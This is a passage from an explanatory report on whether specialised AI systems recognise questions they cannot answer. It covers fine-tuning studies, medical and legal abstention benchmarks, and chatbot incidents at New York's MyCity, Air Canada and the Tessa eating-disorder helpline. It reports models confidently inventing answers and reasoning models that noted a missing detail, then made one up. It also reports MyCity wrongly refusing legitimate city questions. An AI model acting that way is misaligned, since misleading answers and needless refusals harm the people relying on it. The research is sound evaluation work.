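These results measure accuracy, which is a poor guide to whether a model recognises its limits. On Jeong's exam questions, "I don't know" would have scored the same as a wrong answer, and a model forced to choose a letter could not give that response at all. The suite that Warner and colleagues used includes a benchmark with unanswerable questions, but an average win rate doesn't show which questions a medical model improved on.

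### Teaching a model facts that are new to it

Specialist training could also make a model more likely to invent answers. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model from 2023, and short factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation.

They first tested which facts the model already knew by asking it each question 170 times, with varied examples in the prompt and some randomness in the replies. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never produced it. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on equal-sized training sets with different shares of unknown facts, and tested each copy on other questions.

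The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. They did almost no harm if training stopped at its best point, after 5 to 10 passes through the training set, because the model had learned few of them by then. With longer training, accuracy on the test questions fell roughly in a straight line:

accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K and U are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned, each as a share of the training set. If the model learns unknown examples that make up a tenth of the set, its accuracy falls by about 0.8 percentage points. The model answered every question, so each right answer it lost became a wrong one.

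Training only on unknown facts did the most damage. On questions that the original model got right whichever examples it was given, the fine-tuned model scored 95.6% after the best amount of training, but only 55.8% after 50 passes, when it had learned the whole training set. A model trained for just as long on well-known facts scored 98.4% on the same questions, so long training alone did not cause the drop.

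Gekhman and colleagues propose that training on an unknown fact teaches the model to give answers that nothing in its earlier training supports, and that the model then does the same with other questions. They support this with the finding that the harm spread to kinds of question absent from the training set. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could lead the model to give wrong answers about who founded a company. This explanation is plausible, but accuracy could also have fallen because the new facts partly overwrote old ones.

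They also tried replacing the answers to the unknown training questions with "I don't know". The table shows the results when half the training set was unknown facts. The shares are calculated from the model's coverage and its accuracy on the questions it answered.

| Training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers, stopped at the best point | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| "I don't know" for unknown facts, stopped at the best point | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
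| Real answers, 50 passes | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" for unknown facts, 50 passes | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

At the best stopping point, the change removed about five wrong answers for every right one. For a medical assistant, that would usually be an excellent trade-off. The model evidently learned to decline questions it had never seen, which many of the models trained to refuse off-topic requests failed to do.

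The experiment used one model and one-line answers, and it did not cover continued training on large amounts of text, which is how most medical models start. It applies more directly to a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own protocols or on recently approved drugs, since those facts are likely to be new to the model. The hospital could test the model on the new material, find that the model had learned it well, and miss the damage to its answers on other topics.

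### An organ that does not exist

MetaMedQA, a benchmark that Griot and colleagues published in *Nature Communications* in 2025, tests whether a model recognises medical questions it cannot answer. According to *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026), it has 1,373 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, each with four ordinary options plus "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer".

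For 1,096 questions, one of the four ordinary options is right. For another 115, which Griot and colleagues altered from exam questions, all four are wrong and the right choice is "None of the above". The remaining 162 have no answer. A hundred of these are about an organ that Griot and colleagues made up, so medical training could not supply an answer. Others are malformed, for example because they refer to media that the model doesn't receive.

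The original study found that GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, chose "I don't know" for only 3.7% of the unanswerable questions. Two studies from 2026 tested newer models. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional*, published in May, tested two OpenAI models. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho ran their tests in late September, mainly on Jev, the commercial model that picks from a list without writing text.

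| Model | Results from | All questions right | "None of the above" recognised | Unanswerable questions recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | May 2026 | 56.4% | 19.1% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 84.9% | 67.8% | 56.2% |
| Jev 1.13 | September 2026 | 74.8% | 53.9% | 10.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol, with reasoning | September 2026 | 82.7% | 73.9% | 8.6% |

GPT-6 Sol got 94.6% of the ordinary questions right but recognised only 14 of the 162 unanswerable ones. The unanswerable questions made up 12% of the benchmark but accounted for 148 of the model's 237 errors. The model gave a probability of at least 90% to 180 of its wrong choices, so rejecting answers below 90% confidence would have missed most of them.

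The most likely reason GPT-6 Sol did so much worse than the older GPT-5.5 is the form of the test. The May study required each model to state its confidence and whether it needed more information, which may have prompted it to consider that something was missing. A real difference in ability is unlikely to explain the gap, because GPT-4.1 nano, a small model that got barely half the questions right, also recognised about three times as many unanswerable questions as GPT-6 Sol.

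The original study supports this. When Griot and colleagues warned GPT-4o that some questions might be unanswerable, the share it recognised rose from 3.7% to between 44.4% and 51.8%, depending on the prompt, so it still missed about half. Much of the failure therefore comes from the model's default of picking an answer when given an exam question. An operator can change that default with a one-sentence warning, but should then check how many answerable questions the model starts to decline.

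The scoring is also a little harsh, because "None of the above" is a defensible reply to a question about an organ that doesn't exist. On the 100 questions about the invented organ, Jev chose an ordinary option 52 times, "None of the above" 38 times and "I don't know" 10 times. If "None of the above" counts as safe along with "I don't know", Jev avoided a made-up answer on 36% of all the unanswerable questions instead of 10.5%.

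Jev chose "I don't know" only 18 times in the whole benchmark, and 17 of those choices were right. Both models had trouble with inconclusive evidence. When the correct answer to a research question, based on an abstract, was "maybe", Jev chose it 27.3% of the time and GPT-6 Sol 25.5%.

### When the right diagnosis is not among the options

In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) replaced the right answer to medical questions with an option to abstain. This resembles the case of a patient whose disease was missing from INTERNIST-I's list, except that the models could reject the list. The researchers also instructed the models to abstain once they had ruled out the other options, so the models had more warning than GPT-6 Sol did.

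The researchers tested 17 models, including GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from late 2025. The hardest questions came from real cases in a medical journal and offered three wrong diagnoses and "None of the above". GPT-5.2 correctly chose "None of the above" about half the time, and GPT-4o did so 30% of the time. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time, and several of the open models did worse than that.

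The wording of the abstention option mattered a great deal. GPT-5.2 abstained in only 25% of cases when the option read "I don't know" instead of "None of the above", and in 20% when it read "I need assistance". All three options avoid a wrong diagnosis equally well, but "I need assistance" comes closest to graceful failure because it gives the user a reason to consult someone else. On average, the 17 models chose it least often.

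Larger models were better at finding the right diagnosis when it was on the list, but they improved less at noticing when it was missing. In the Gemma and Llama families, the gap between these two abilities grew with size. Each extra wrong option lowered GPT-5.2's abstention rate three to four times as fast as its accuracy, even though adding wrong diagnoses doesn't make any of them more likely to be right.

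### Missing details and the effect of reasoning training

Most real questions are not multiple choice. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains over 35,000 questions that a model should not answer directly, from 20 datasets in medicine and many other fields. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise or depend on personal opinion. Others concern events after the model's training, leave the user's intention unclear or omit a necessary detail.

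For example, a dog owner whose vet has prescribed 5 milligrams of a steroid per kilogram of body weight might ask how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight. MYCIN could warn a physician about missing facts because its rules specified which facts it needed. A language model has no such list and has to work out from the question that the weight is missing.

The benchmark gives a model credit for any reply that expresses doubt, asks for the missing detail or points out the problem. A small language model judged the replies and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. The 20 models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, did almost perfectly on one set of questions with no known answer, but on MediQ, a medical set, they abstained on almost none of the questions that called for it. Larger models did hardly any better than small ones. When models did abstain, they were usually right to, as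 Jev was in 17 of its 18 abstentions.

Reasoning training, which rewards a model for working through a problem at length and reaching the right final answer, made models worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they came from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less often on average when they should have, and the drop extended to mathematics and science, the subjects this training focuses on. Sometimes a model wrote in its reasoning that a detail was missing, then made one up and gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models have internal signs of whether a problem can be solved but often fail to act on them.

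A probable cause is that nearly all the training problems have answers, so a model gets no reward for replying that a problem has none. Results for Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training, fit this explanation. Its later training stages together increased abstention on most kinds of unanswerable question, but the last stage, which rewarded answers that could be verified as correct, reduced it.

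Giving a model more room to reason raised its accuracy but generally made it abstain even less. The medical results from 2026 are more favourable to reasoning. GPT-6 Sol recognised 14 of MetaMedQA's unanswerable questions with reasoning and 7 without. In Guo and colleagues' tests, telling models to reason step by step raised abstention by an average of 8.5 percentage points on one set of exam questions but only 2.4 on the journal cases. On those cases, it also lowered accuracy by 2 points when the right diagnosis was available.

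## Legal research tools that answer from a document database

An operator can also narrow a system through retrieval, by choosing a collection of documents and hoping the model answers only from those. The best-studied examples are American legal research tools. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, have long dominated that market, and both introduced such AI tools in late 2023.

### From a question to a cited answer

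A lawyer types a question in ordinary English. The tool usually converts the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and compares it with the embeddings of passages in its database. Simpler systems look for shared words instead. The tool then puts the best-matching passages into the model's prompt along with the question, and the model writes an answer with links to the documents.

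Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, compare answering from retrieved documents to taking an open-book exam. If a lawyer asks when a court decided an obscure case, a model working from memory may give a plausible but wrong year. If the case record is in its prompt, the model only has to copy the year from it.

Vendors made strong claims about these tools. Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought, promised that its assistant would either answer from reliable legal sources or not "answer at all". A Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval reduced hallucinations (a model's false or invented statements) "to nearly zero". LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

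The procedure doesn't guarantee any of this. The model keeps everything it learned in training, as it does with a system prompt. Unless the designers set a minimum similarity, the search also returns the closest passages even when they match poorly, much as QMR always ranked some disease first.

### The Stanford study

Magesh and colleagues, most at Stanford, tested the vendors' promises with 202 questions. They registered the questions publicly before the test, so they could not pick only those that made the tools look bad. Eighty were general legal questions, some from bar exam practice material. Another 70 depended on place or date, such as those about overturned cases, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The remaining 22 rested on a false premise; one asked for a case establishing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise reach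 someone's solar panels.

The team graded the answers by hand. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. It counted as incomplete if the tool declined, missed the point of the question or gave correct information without a citation. Another grader, who had not seen the first grades, agreed with 85% of them on a sample of 48 answers.

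| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | about 20% | 62% | just over 17% | nearly half |

*What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (LLRX, 2026) reports that GPT-4, working without documents, hallucinated on 43% of the questions. All three products hallucinated less often, but they compare less well in the last column, which is calculated from the others. Ask Practical Law AI searched only Thomson Reuters' own practical articles, so it often had nothing to answer from. It made few errors mainly because it answered few questions. Magesh and colleagues found that when it and the Westlaw tool did answer, they were not significantly more trustworthy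 than GPT-4. Only Lexis+ AI clearly combined a high answer rate with far fewer errors.

The comparison probably favours the products a little, because the team told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary. It also can't separate the effect of retrieval from that of the vendors' other engineering.

### A judge who never existed

In one exchange, the team asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool offered *Luther v. Locke*, a 2010 decision from a federal court in Virginia, with a working citation. The case is real, but a Judge Brinkema wrote the opinion, and the tool's next sentence implied that a third judge, Ellis, had written it. The opinion also wasn't notable, since the court never formally published it and only one decision outside the same dispute has cited it.

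The team suspects that the search matched the names. The plaintiff was called William Luther, and the short opinion uses the word "judge" nine times, so its embedding was probably close to the question's. The model then presented the closest match as the answer, much as medical models picked answers to questions about an invented organ. The citation was still "hallucination-free" in LexisNexis's narrow sense, because it linked to a real case.

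Sometimes the cited source contradicted the answer. Ask Practical Law AI stated that courts judge certain abortion restrictions by the "undue burden" standard, which the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. It cited three articles that discuss the change, including one with "After the Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title.

Poor search contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations. At Westlaw, the more common problem was faulty reasoning, which was present in 61% of hallucinations and often involved relevant documents that the search had found. In one case, Westlaw's tool reported the opposite of what the Supreme Court had decided, an error that a better search engine would not have prevented.

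The tools did best on the false-premise questions, and often corrected the user. They scored well partly because the team accepted "no relevant sources found" as a correct reply to these questions.

### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study, from May 2024, did not include Westlaw's tool. In a statement printed in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), Thomson Reuters complained that the researchers had used Ask Practical Law AI to research cases and statutes, which was "not its intended use". Stanford replied that the company had refused several requests for access to the Westlaw tool. Thomson Reuters then granted access, and the team added the tool to the study. It hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

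The complaint still includes a fair point about deployment scope. If Thomson Reuters did not intend Ask Practical Law AI for such questions, its many incomplete answers were partly a success. But the company marketed the underlying articles for general legal research, and the tool accepted any legal question, so users could not easily tell which questions it was intended for.

Mike Dahn, Westlaw's head of product management, responded to the updated study on a Thomson Reuters blog. He wrote that the company's own tests showed about 90% accuracy on the questions customers actually ask, and that the study included types of question the company rarely or never saw. He conceded that such products could be more explicit about their specific limitations. LexisNexis said that its data suggested a much lower hallucination rate, and that it had released an improved version in late April, just after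 the team tested the old one.

Magesh and colleagues agree that their questions were deliberately hard and that their hallucination rates are not estimates for ordinary use. But the difficulty of the special categories doesn't fully explain the results, because the tools also hallucinated often on the general questions. The study is strong evidence that retrieval had not solved the problem of hallucination in 2024, but weaker evidence of how often a typical lawyer would have encountered it.

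### Later tests

No public retest of the current Lexis and Westlaw tools seems to exist. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) tested three smaller legal products, ChatGPT and a group of lawyers on 200 legal research questions. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that all four AI products beat the lawyers and scored within four points of each other. So specialisation gave the legal products little or no advantage over a general one. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then did not want its results published.

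Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight researcher-built systems that used two search methods and four language models. The systems answered from the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, and Luxembourg's civil code. The best system overall combined keyword search with GPT-5. It made at least one unsupported claim in 20% of its answers about the GDPR and 8% of those about the civil code. The highest rate was 48%, from a system using a small Llama model.

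Only 1.5% of the GPT-5 system's individual claims about the GDPR lacked support, but its answers contained 18 claims on average. If the errors were independent, the share of answers with at least one would be:

1 − 0.985^18 ≈ 24%

That is close to the 20% observed. A long answer therefore needs a very low error rate per claim to be safe as a whole. The Westlaw tool in the Stanford study also produced the longest answers, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI.

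Unlike Magesh's team, Das and colleagues found high hallucination rates for false-premise questions, at least among those that legal experts wrote by hand. Both studies had few such questions, so it is hard to tell which result is more typical.

### Questions that the documents seem to answer

A tool can fairly easily decline a question about football if its database contains only court opinions. Declining is much harder when the database holds a document on the exact subject of the question but the document lacks the answer. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, give the example of a question that claims the "page not found" error, code 404, is named after a room in a famous laboratory, and asks which laboratory. A passage explaining that a mistyped address can cause the error is highly relevant but doesn't help answer the question.

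Peng, Evfimievski and colleagues (2025), in *ELOQ*, generated over 10,000 questions of this kind from about 2,000 news articles, most of them too recent for the tested models to have learned about in training. They made the questions as follows:

1. A language model listed the main facts in an article.
2. The researchers hid a third of the facts, and the model guessed them from the rest. They repeated this with the other thirds, for several rounds.
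3. The model discarded every guess that the article supported.
4. It turned the remaining guesses into questions and removed any that the article could answer.

One article reported that the American football player Justin Jefferson was fit to play again. The resulting question was how his catching ability had influenced his team's decision to recruit him in 2020, which the article never mentions. People checked a sample of the answerable and unanswerable questions and found that about 95% had the right label.

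Peng and colleagues call these questions out-of-scope. In this report's terms, most are beyond the competence boundary but inside the deployment scope, since an operator would want to answer them if it had better documents. Depending on the search method, the article behind the question ranked first among all 2,000 articles for 46% to 56% of the questions, so a real system would often give the model the article that doesn't help.

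The researchers then gave each model the article and the question, and measured how often it pointed out that the article had no answer.

| Model | Basic prompt | With two worked examples | Told to reason and to state if there is no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 14% | 62% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69% | 81% | 77% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71% | 82% | 92% |

The last prompt made two changes at once, so the larger model's improvement may come more from the explicit instruction than from the reasoning. These models are also old. The test used only unanswerable questions, so the table doesn't show how many answerable questions a model would have declined under the better prompts.

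Peng and colleagues also trained probes on three of the models, and each probe detected unanswerable questions better than the model itself did when asked directly. The models evidently encoded information about whether a question was answerable that their direct answers did not fully reflect.

### How partial evidence changes the answer

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a set of passages as sufficient if it contains enough information to give a plausible, definite answer to the question. The paper found that retrieval made models abstain less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84% of questions without passages and 52% with them. The share fell from 100% to 19% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, but only from 34% to 31% for GPT-4o.

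Some of this decline is desirable, because the passages often supply the answer. To find out whether the decline went too far, the team had people judge whether the passages were sufficient for each of 115 difficult questions. The passages were sufficient for 55% of the questions.

| Model | Wrong, sufficient passages | Declined, sufficient passages | Wrong, insufficient passages | Declined, insufficient passages |
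|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 11% | 37% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 5% | 15% | 62% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14% | 2% | 40% | 50% |
| Gemma 27B | 25% | 3% | 35% | 56% |

Claude was the most reliable model when the passages were sufficient, but when they weren't, it gave a wrong answer to more than a third of the questions. Only 52 questions had insufficient passages, so the exact ranking of the models means little.

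Rashtchian and Juan, who worked on the same study, give more dramatic figures. Gemma answered 10% of questions wrongly when given no passages and 66% when given insufficient ones. However, the 66% covers only questions for which the search hadn't found enough information, and these may have been harder to begin with.

The comparison is cleaner for Mistral 7B, a small open model, because it was tested on the same questions with and without retrieved passages. On a set that requires combining several facts, retrieval raised the share of right answers from 7% to 29%. Wrong answers fell only from 64% to 59%, because most of the gain came from questions the model had declined to answer without retrieval. On an easier set, wrong answers fell from 60% to 44%. Retrieval made the model much more useful, but it reduced confident errors much less than the rise in accuracy suggests.

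Training Mistral to reply "I don't know" did not help. When that was the correct reply for a fifth of the training examples, the model declined at most about 2% of the harder questions, and its wrong answers rose to about 75%. The same idea had worked well for Gekhman and colleagues, whose model answered from memory.

Gemini 1.5 Pro did better as a separate check, judging whether passages were sufficient with 93% accuracy when given one worked example. Declining whenever passages were insufficient would have lost correct answers, because large models still answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly, from memory, inference or luck. Joren and colleagues therefore combined a cheaper model's judgement of sufficiency with the answering model's own confidence, and used a threshold on the result to decide when to answer. This raised accuracy on the answered questions by up to 10%. *Unlocking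 dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a later system in which the model keeps searching until it has enough information.

This kind of check has a serious gap for legal tools because it would usually pass an overruled case. Joren's definition deliberately allows a sufficient passage to contain a wrong answer, since nobody knows the right one in advance, and an overruled case usually gives a definite answer. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a source supports a legal claim only for the right jurisdiction, date and court, among other conditions. Text similarity doesn't measure any of these conditions.

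### When the right case is missing

In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) tested newer models on a legal version of the problem. Each of 5,314 questions gave an excerpt from a court opinion that cites an earlier case, and the model had to choose the earlier case's holding (the legal point it decided) from a list. In 1,670 questions, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, which made "none of the listed holdings" the correct choice.

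Six language models picked a holding anyway in 38% to 86% of those questions. Jev, the commercial model that picks from a list, did so in 30%, but it also wrongly chose "none" for 26% of the questions that had a right answer, compared with under 8% for each language model. Jev made about 130 fewer wrong citations than Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most cautious of the language models, but at least 660 more unnecessary abstentions. That is about five extra lookups for each wrong citation avoided, which a lawyer might well accept. A language model's wrong citations fell by half when its answers were accepted only if a second model of Jev's type agreed.

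Demir tested inexpensive models at low reasoning settings and did not test commercial research tools. Stronger models may do better, but the test gives no reason to assume they will easily detect a missing authority.

### Errors with real citations

In the Stanford study, the best legal product gave wrong or badly supported answers less than half as often as GPT-4. This substantially reduces confident errors but falls far short of the near-elimination that vendors promised. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) also notes that most reported court cases involving invented citations came from consumer chatbots rather than legal research products.

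The remaining errors are harder to catch. A lawyer who looks up an invented case finds nothing and learns of the mistake within a minute. If the case exists, the lawyer has to read it, work out what the court decided and check that no later court has overruled it. For this reason, Magesh and colleagues consider errors about real cases potentially more dangerous than invented cases. Demir cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations. In 933 of them, someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support.

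Dahn argued that users can typically spot a wrong answer quickly from its references and from KeyCite, Westlaw's system for flagging cases that are no longer good law. This is a reasonable defence if lawyers check, but checking every claim takes much of the time the tool was meant to save. The Westlaw tool also seems to have weakened the safeguard. Magesh and colleagues repeatedly found it stating a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the software removed citations to flagged cases after the model had written its answer, but left the sentences in place. If so, lawyers saw the bad rule without the flag that would have warned them about it.

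## Public chatbots in New York, at Air Canada and at an eating-disorder helpline

A lawyer who doubts an AI research tool can open the cited case and read it. People usually ask a government or company chatbot because they don't know the rules, so they have little chance of spotting a wrong answer.

New York City released the MyCity chatbot for business owners in autumn 2023, under Mayor Eric Adams. It ran on Microsoft's AI service, and the city advertised it as a source of "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages". It apparently worked by retrieval, like the legal research tools.

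### Wrong answers to ordinary business questions

In March 2024 The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, and the local newsroom THE CITY published tests of the chatbot. The answers below come from The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) and from the original investigation as quoted in Techdirt's *NYC Officials Are Mad*.

| Question | MyCity's answer | Rule in New York |
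|---|---|---|
| Can an employer take workers' tips? | Yes | No, though tips can sometimes count towards the minimum wage |
| Can a business refuse cash? | Yes | No, under a city law from 2020 |
| Are there rules on telling staff about schedule changes? | No | Yes |
| Can a funeral home conceal its prices? | Yes | No |
| Can a landlord turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers? | Yes | No, except in rare cases |

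All five questions were within the stated scope, including the last, since a landlord runs a business. DailyAI reported two errors, also within that scope, that a housing director at Legal Services NYC had found. The chatbot had answered that landlords could lock tenants out and charge any rent they liked.

One documented error was arguably outside the chatbot's scope. A tenants' lawyer asked whether New Yorkers can withhold rent if their landlord doesn't make repairs, and the chatbot answered with a firm no. This is a tenant's question rather than a business owner's, though a landlord might ask a very similar one. When The Markup submitted the same question twice, both answers were very different from the one the lawyer received.

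Even a perfect detector of out-of-scope queries would therefore have prevented almost none of the published errors. The reporters chose questions a business owner might ask, so their tests show little about how the chatbot handled out-of-scope topics such as football or medicine.

Nobody outside the project could tell whether the search had missed the right page or the model had misread it. Some of the answers would have been right in much of the United States, where no general law requires shops to accept cash or landlords to accept vouchers. The model may have filled gaps in the retrieved pages with the more common rule from its training. That wouldn't explain the answer about tips, because federal law also bars employers from keeping them.

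Adams kept the chatbot online and promised to fix it. One of his advisers compared it to MapQuest, the online map service, which had also improved after its early days. The city corrected some answers and added warnings. Brick Underground's *We asked NYC’s chatbot our real estate questions* mentions one of these warnings, that the chatbot had limited knowledge outside business topics. The city also appeared to limit the questions the chatbot would answer, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

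### The 2025 audit

In March 2025 the city widened the chatbot's scope again, adding material from 311, its general enquiry service. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found many false refusals by the chatbot that summer.

The technology office had itself reviewed 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered. The chatbot had failed to answer 23 of them, including who the mayor was and how to apply for childcare. The 48 questions were a small part of the summer's traffic, so this result doesn't give a false refusal rate for the whole service.

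The refusal message made matters worse. When the auditors asked where a restaurant could put its trash, the chatbot replied that it had no information because its knowledge was limited to New York City government topics. Trash disposal is one of those topics, so a user would wrongly conclude that the city had nothing to offer on it. When the auditors repeated the question word for word, they got a detailed answer.

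Small changes in wording, even writing "nyc" instead of "NYC", could also change the result. A request for a summer camp for a "kid 5 year old" failed, while one for a "5 year old kid" succeeded. The auditors said this could particularly disadvantage people with learning disabilities or limited English.

The city said the chatbot was over 95% accurate, with almost no hallucinations. The auditors objected that the city had divided by the number of prompts it had recorded rather than the number of questions people had asked. Dividing by questions asked gave 84.8% to 92.7% for August. Both calculations relied on the city's own grading, and the city's rate left out answers it had marked as having "room for improvement".

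The auditors and the city also disagreed about user feedback. Users asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August, but only 70 people rated an answer, and 50 of those ratings were negative. The auditors reported this as 71% dissatisfaction. The city divided the negative ratings by all responses and got about 2.25%. Neither figure is an error rate, because annoyed users are probably more likely to leave a rating, and a user who believes a wrong answer has no reason to complain.

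Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and put its cost at around half a million dollars. By 4 February the city had taken it down and was directing visitors to its main website. In July, City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) described his administration as beginning to use AI, although he personally avoided it.

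### Moffatt v. Air Canada

At a panel in March 2024, New York's commissioner for small businesses mentioned a lawsuit over Air Canada's chatbot and said that this "can't happen to government". *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, sets out the facts of the lawsuit.

On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, but under the policy on that page, the airline did not accept requests after the trip.

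Moffatt bought full-price flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back and applied for the refund within a week. Air Canada refused to pay it. In February 2023, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

The tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was misleading and careless, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

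Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page. The tribunal answered that customers have no way to know which part of a website is accurate, and should not have to check one part against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees.

Nobody has established that the chatbot was a language model. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how it worked, although *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a legal commentary (Sookman, 2024), calls it an "AI chatbot". The conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The employee also wrote that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot, which suggests that the answer was stored text somebody could edit. If so, the error was closer to a wrong entry in XCON's parts database than to a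 hallucination. Either way, it was a confident error about a subject the chatbot was meant to cover.

### Tessa, with and without a script

Psychologists built Tessa to help prevent eating disorders in at-risk women aged 18 to 30. The original version led users through an introduction and eight conversations on subjects such as body ideals in the media, exercise and bingeing. The team wrote all the replies in advance. Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022), in *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*, reviewed 52,129 comments from 2,409 users to find where the script failed.

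The most common problem was that users gave answers nobody had anticipated. The chatbot, Tessa, asked users to list things that made them feel good about themselves, and one replied that she hated her appearance and had no friends or achievements. Tessa gave the scripted response, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" Another user wrote that she had felt best about her body when she was underweight and could see her bones, and Tessa praised her for recognising a moment of confidence.

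Older expert systems were brittle in the same way, and in that last case the brittleness was potentially harmful. But the team could find the bad replies and change them. They replaced most of the automatic praise with neutral wording and used an algorithm that classified each comment as positive, negative or unsure to select a more suitable reply. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that, because of this algorithm, Tessa was never truly rule-based. The algorithm was still far from a language model, because it helped select replies and did not write new ones. In the last 26,305 comments, after many of the changes, the reviewers found only a few minor errors. The whole review took at most 60 hours of reading over six months.

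The scripted programme also seems to have worked. According to *NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice*, a trial with more than 700 volunteers found that it reduced eating-disorder symptoms and new cases, at least in the short term. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* lists Tessa among the chatbots that proved effective in randomised trials.

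Cass, the company that operated Tessa, later added a feature that could generate new answers. Cass's founder said the change was made in 2022, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), which offered Tessa to the public, said it had not known about the change and would not have approved it. Cass said the contract covered it.

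In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had had an eating disorder since childhood, asked Tessa, the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) chatbot, how it supported people with eating disorders. Tessa soon began giving weight-loss advice. It recommended losing one to two pounds a week, eating no more than 2,000 calories a day and maintaining a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. NEDA took Tessa down within a day of receiving Maxwell's screenshots of the conversation.

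Maxwell's question was clearly within scope, and the answer was ordinary diet advice that might have sounded harmless to most people but was dangerous for those likely to read it. A topic filter or a check against general medical sources could easily have let the advice through. The risk was also greater than in the trial, because the researchers had screened out women who already had an eating disorder, while NEDA's website attracted them.

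Generated text may not explain every complaint about Tessa. In October 2022, another specialist reported that it recommended "healthy" snacks over "unhealthy" ones. Cass attributed that advice to the script, but the psychologist who had led the original team denied that the team had written it. The safety of scripted text depends on the people who can edit it.

### What incident reports leave out

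These three cases became known because somebody noticed an error and publicised it. Such reports are good evidence that a failure can happen, but they don't show how often it does. The OECD's *NYC MyCity Chatbot Gives Dangerous, Illegal Advice to Businesses* (2024), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes the wrong advice on housing and labour law. To estimate a failure rate, one would need to know how many questions people asked and grade a random sample of the answers.

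Successes rarely get into the record, because newspapers have little reason to report that a chatbot helped a shopkeeper get the right permit or sensibly referred one to a city office. Incident reports also miss many failures. Moffatt discovered the error only by applying for the refund, so a passenger who never applied would not have found out.

For the same reason, the cases can't show whether narrow chatbots fail more often than general ones. The press may ignore a wrong answer from a general assistant that it would report if it came from a city government's chatbot.

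### The GOV.UK Chat pilots

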